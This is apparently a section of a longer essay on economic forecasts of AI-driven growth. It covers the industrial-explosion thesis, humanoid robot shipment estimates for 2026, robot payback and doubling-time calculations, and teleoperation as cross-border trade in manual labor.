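Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of AI development based on computing power with models of automation and economic growth, and lets users change the settings to see how the economy responds. Investment faces adjustment costs, so expanding the capital stock quickly costs more than expanding it slowly. These costs could roughly represent the time it takes to build robot factories. But none of the three parts is a model of robotics, so anyone who expects robots to lag behind software has to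 express that lag through the general settings. A forecast of explosive growth from a model like this isn't evidence that robots will arrive in time to cause it.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how AI could remove the physical limit. At first, AI would tell human workers what to do at each step, so that people with little training could do skilled manual work. This reverses teleoperation, in which a person directs a machine. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI-directed labor could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

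Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants that robots need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this whole system could copy itself about once a year using existing physical technology. They describe a later, more speculative stage based on nanotechnology.

The tenfold gain from AI-directed workers within a few years seems high. Suppose 60 percent of workers in the example economy do mental work. If all of them switched to physical work and did it as well as existing physical workers, physical work would rise 2.5-fold. The remaining fourfold increase would have to come from better management, longer factory hours and more equipment per worker, which would itself have to be made.

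Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the yearly doubling with a separate calculation. He starts from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaces each industry's workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if construction takes a realistic amount of time. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 20 months.

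Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. An economy that already has capable robots can therefore grow quickly even if they are expensive. The calculation doesn't show when such robots will exist, because Binder assumes AI that can do all human mental work and argues that this AI could also run machinery.

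Binder also describes a slower start. Most of today's factories make consumer goods, and machine tools are scarce, so total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that production could eventually grow faster than these rates, because today's methods suit expensive human labor.

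Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, assuming it works as fast as a person. If it takes seven times as long, about the ratio Zhou and colleagues measured for household tasks under teleoperation, payback takes about 42 weeks, provided the robot never breaks and has work all night. If it works at a third of human speed for 2,000 hours a year, payback takes a year and a half. The payback period depends on durability and hours of use as well as speed.

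If people must still do one task in 20, Binder expects workers from the other 19 to move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The same movement of workers explains the difference between the 3.6-fold and 72-fold results above. It works best if most people can easily learn the remaining tasks, which may be true of connecting a cable in the dark but probably isn't true of repairing a chemical plant.

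### Growth rates on record

No whole economy has come close to doubling every year. China's doubled about every seven years during its fastest decades. Production of some goods has grown faster. Denain and Rivière give the rates for several kinds of robot. In 2025, factories made about 570,000 robot arms, with production doubling roughly every eight years. They also made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, with production doubling every three and a half years. Production of four-legged robots, at about 81,000, doubled every ten months, and production of humanoids, at about 16,000, doubled every six months.

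Industrial arms have by far the longest record, but their slow growth partly reflects their limitations. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* notes that setting up an arm for a job can cost several times as much as the arm, because engineers have to plan every movement. Demand would presumably grow much faster if an arm could learn a job by itself, so the eight-year doubling time is a fair guide only to the spread of robots that need expert setup.

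The growth rate for humanoids is unreliable for the opposite reason. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand requires little new industrial capacity. Denain and Rivière also note that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely, with the highest more than 50% above the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, for Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC.

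Only Counterpoint's count extends to September. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000. Scaling the other first-half counts in the same proportion gives:

| Count | First half of 2026 | Rough total for 2026 |
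|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 47,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 54,000 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 61,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | 30,000 | 74,000 |

The firms may disagree about which machines are humanoids, or about whether an order counts before delivery. The alliance also has a reason to present its industry as large. Estimates of China's share differ too. Koetsier's headline gives 95 percent, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), also citing IDC, gives 77.9 percent. The two figures would be compatible if one counts robots made by Chinese companies and the other counts robots received by customers in China.

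The disagreement between counts hardly matters for long-run forecasts. The highest total is less than twice the lowest, so if shipments double every year, the choice of count shifts the forecast by about eight months at most.

Some forecasts for 2026 were too low and others too high. TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted in April that Chinese output would nearly double. According to Counterpoint, world shipments in the first half were nearly four times those of a year earlier. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments would require more than three times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third.

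How humanoid robots are used matters more than exactly how many are shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that entertainment, research and data collection still took more than 60 percent of shipments. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Factories install about 70 times as many robot arms in the same time. DIGITIMES attributes most of the recent growth to shops, theme parks and public places, where a robot may serve mainly to attract attention. Shipments therefore measure manufacturing capacity, and only a small part of them is evidence of robots doing manual work.

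### Eleven doublings

Suppose the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and eventually makes 100 million a year, somewhat more than its output of motor vehicles. That 2,000-fold increase requires annual production to double about 11 times.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022 to 2025 | 5.5 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022 to 2025 | 9 |
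| 12 months | Industrial explosion | 11 |
| 16 months | Omdia's humanoid forecast to 2035 | 15 |
| 42 months | Wheeled robots, 2022 to 2025 | 38 |
| 98 months | Industrial arms, 2022 to 2025 | 90 |

The fourth row uses the research firm Omdia's figures of 13,000 shipments in 2025 and a forecast of nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, reported in Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95 percent a year. That is consistent with the 18,000 shipments for 2025 in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*, and it means shipments would almost double every year. An ordinary market forecast therefore has the same growth rate as the industrial explosion, but only for one small product.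 Human workers would still build the robots, and suppliers could divert parts from other industries.

Later doublings are harder because there is less existing capacity to divert. Precision-gear supply currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, a level only a little over three doublings away. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and 100 million a year would take about 200. They also find that wars and similar shocks have sped up production by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. With that speedup, production of mature kinds of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. Doubling each year is therefore plausible for a product that everyone urgently wants, but sustaining that pace for 11 years would be new.

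If factories built 100 million robots a year and each lasted five years, 500 million would be in use. Working around the clock at a third of human speed, they would do as much work as about 730 million full-time workers.

Brooks separates the date of an invention from the date of its widespread use. In his forecasts for a robot that can get around almost any home, the earliest affordable product comes nine years after the earliest laboratory demonstration. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he argued that people in the field consistently underestimate how long deployment takes. He pointed out that factories still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays.

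In a task model, the relevant date is when robots become cheaper than workers, so a modeler who enters the date of the first good demonstration will predict growth too early. But production can grow before robots become capable, and companies are already building humanoids that can't do much. If IDC's forecast for 2030 is right and robots become capable that year, only about 7.6 of the 11 doublings will remain.

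### Teleoperation as trade in labor

In all these models, machines replace local workers directly. Teleoperation adds an intermediate stage, in which a person in one country controls a robot working in another. Minsky proposed the idea, and the economist Richard Baldwin developed it in *The Great Convergence* (2016) and *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019). In Baldwin's history, cheap shipping first let people consume goods made far away, and cheap communication then let companies manage factories abroad. Telepresence and remotely controlled robots would let workers sell manual labor in a country without going there. Operators in Manila already do this on a small scale by controlling Telexistence's store robots in Japan.

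To add teleoperation to a task model, an economist needs a third way of doing each task, which uses a robot and some share of a remote worker's time. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour, its operator earns $1.80, and a local worker earns $20. Teleoperation is cheaper than the local worker if the robot takes less than about 2.9 times as long as a person. With no operator, the robot can take up to 4 times as long. If it takes between 2.9 and 4 times as long, local workers keep the job until the robot can work without an operator, and the task is never teleoperated.

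Those figures assume a $50,000 robot that lasts 10,000 working hours. A $20,000 robot that ran continuously for five years would cost about 46 cents an hour. With operators working in shifts, it could take almost 9 times as long as a person to do a task and still be cheaper. The robot's price and lifespan therefore affect whether manual work becomes tradable before it is automated.

Trade in teleoperated labor could lower manual wages in rich countries before any robot works autonomously, and raise them in the countries where operators live. When robots became autonomous, many of the workers who lost their jobs would be abroad. In the country with the robots, most of the effect on employment figures could therefore appear years before automation, with almost none when it arrived.

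Teleoperation would also raise the ceiling on output. If the example economy imported enough remote labor to increase its physical work by half, unlimited mental work would raise output to 3.75 instead of 2.5. The number of available operators would still limit output, and they would get less done per hour than people working by hand.

Costs would shift gradually from labor to machinery as each operator handled more robots. If an operator costs $20 and a robot costs $5, wages fall from 80 percent of the total at one robot per operator to about 5 percent at 70. A model that treats each task as either human or automated has to date automation to a single point in that range. Jones and Tonetti allowed for partly automated tasks in their history, but they defined automation as work without human involvement, so a robot that shares its operator with 69 others would not count as fully automated.

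### Parameters that the evidence can inform

Evidence from teleoperated robots can narrow estimates of the lag between mental and physical automation. For light chores that people have already done by operating cheap robots, the lag depends mostly on software, durability and price. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also leans toward the view that robots' "brains" are the bigger bottleneck. If she is right, AI good enough to control today's robots could put them all to work at once, and the number of robots would become the limit. Forecasts for different manual tasks lie more than a decade apart, so a model should spread those tasks over a range of dates instead of using a single lag.

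The cost of a robot-hour is more uncertain than robot prices suggest. The two machines in the trade example cost 46 cents and $5 an hour. In the teleoperation experiments, tasks took from about 3 times as long for simulated eye surgery to about 11 times as long for household tasks in virtual reality. The work a person does in an hour would therefore cost between about $1.40 and $55 by robot, before repairs. At $1.40, robots would undercut workers almost everywhere, but at $55 they would do so almost nowhere. Measuring how long robots last in daily use would narrow this range more than another price cut would.

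Binder used a US government database of occupations to estimate the share of tasks that robots could cover, looking only at the labor needed to build more machines, power plants and factories. More than half of that labor either becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely. About 6 percent is operating vehicles and other machines, 8 percent is inspecting and reading instruments, and 33 percent needs movement and dexterity. Half of that last group is in factories, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot.

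Binder uses recordings of teleoperated robots as evidence that existing grippers can do much of the dexterous work. He guesses that current machines couldn't do a few percent of tasks, mainly work done by feel out of sight and routing loose cables. He notes that the recordings contain little heavy or forceful work, so the evidence is strongest for light handling. His percentages also exclude cooking, cleaning and care, so they can't be applied to the whole economy.

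Researchers can partly observe how fast robots are adopted. The number of robots shipped is an upper limit on the number at work, and FamilyMart's expansion from 300 stores toward its whole chain will show how fast one proven machine spreads. This evidence doesn't show how fast a general-purpose robot would spread, because none has been on sale.

The evidence from robots cannot determine the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work, because no economy has yet had abundant mental work and scarce physical work. It also cannot show which tasks will take longest to automate, or how quickly robots could reproduce an industrial system that people now run. Laws could slow automation, and patients may prefer a human nurse to a capable robot.

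Wages may give the earliest direct evidence on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. If AI takes over a large share of office work while robots still lag, and cognitive work is a poor substitute for physical work, pay for manual work should rise relative to other pay. The rise could be small if many office workers retrain for manual jobs or if remote operators abroad take the new ones, so economists would need to track both.
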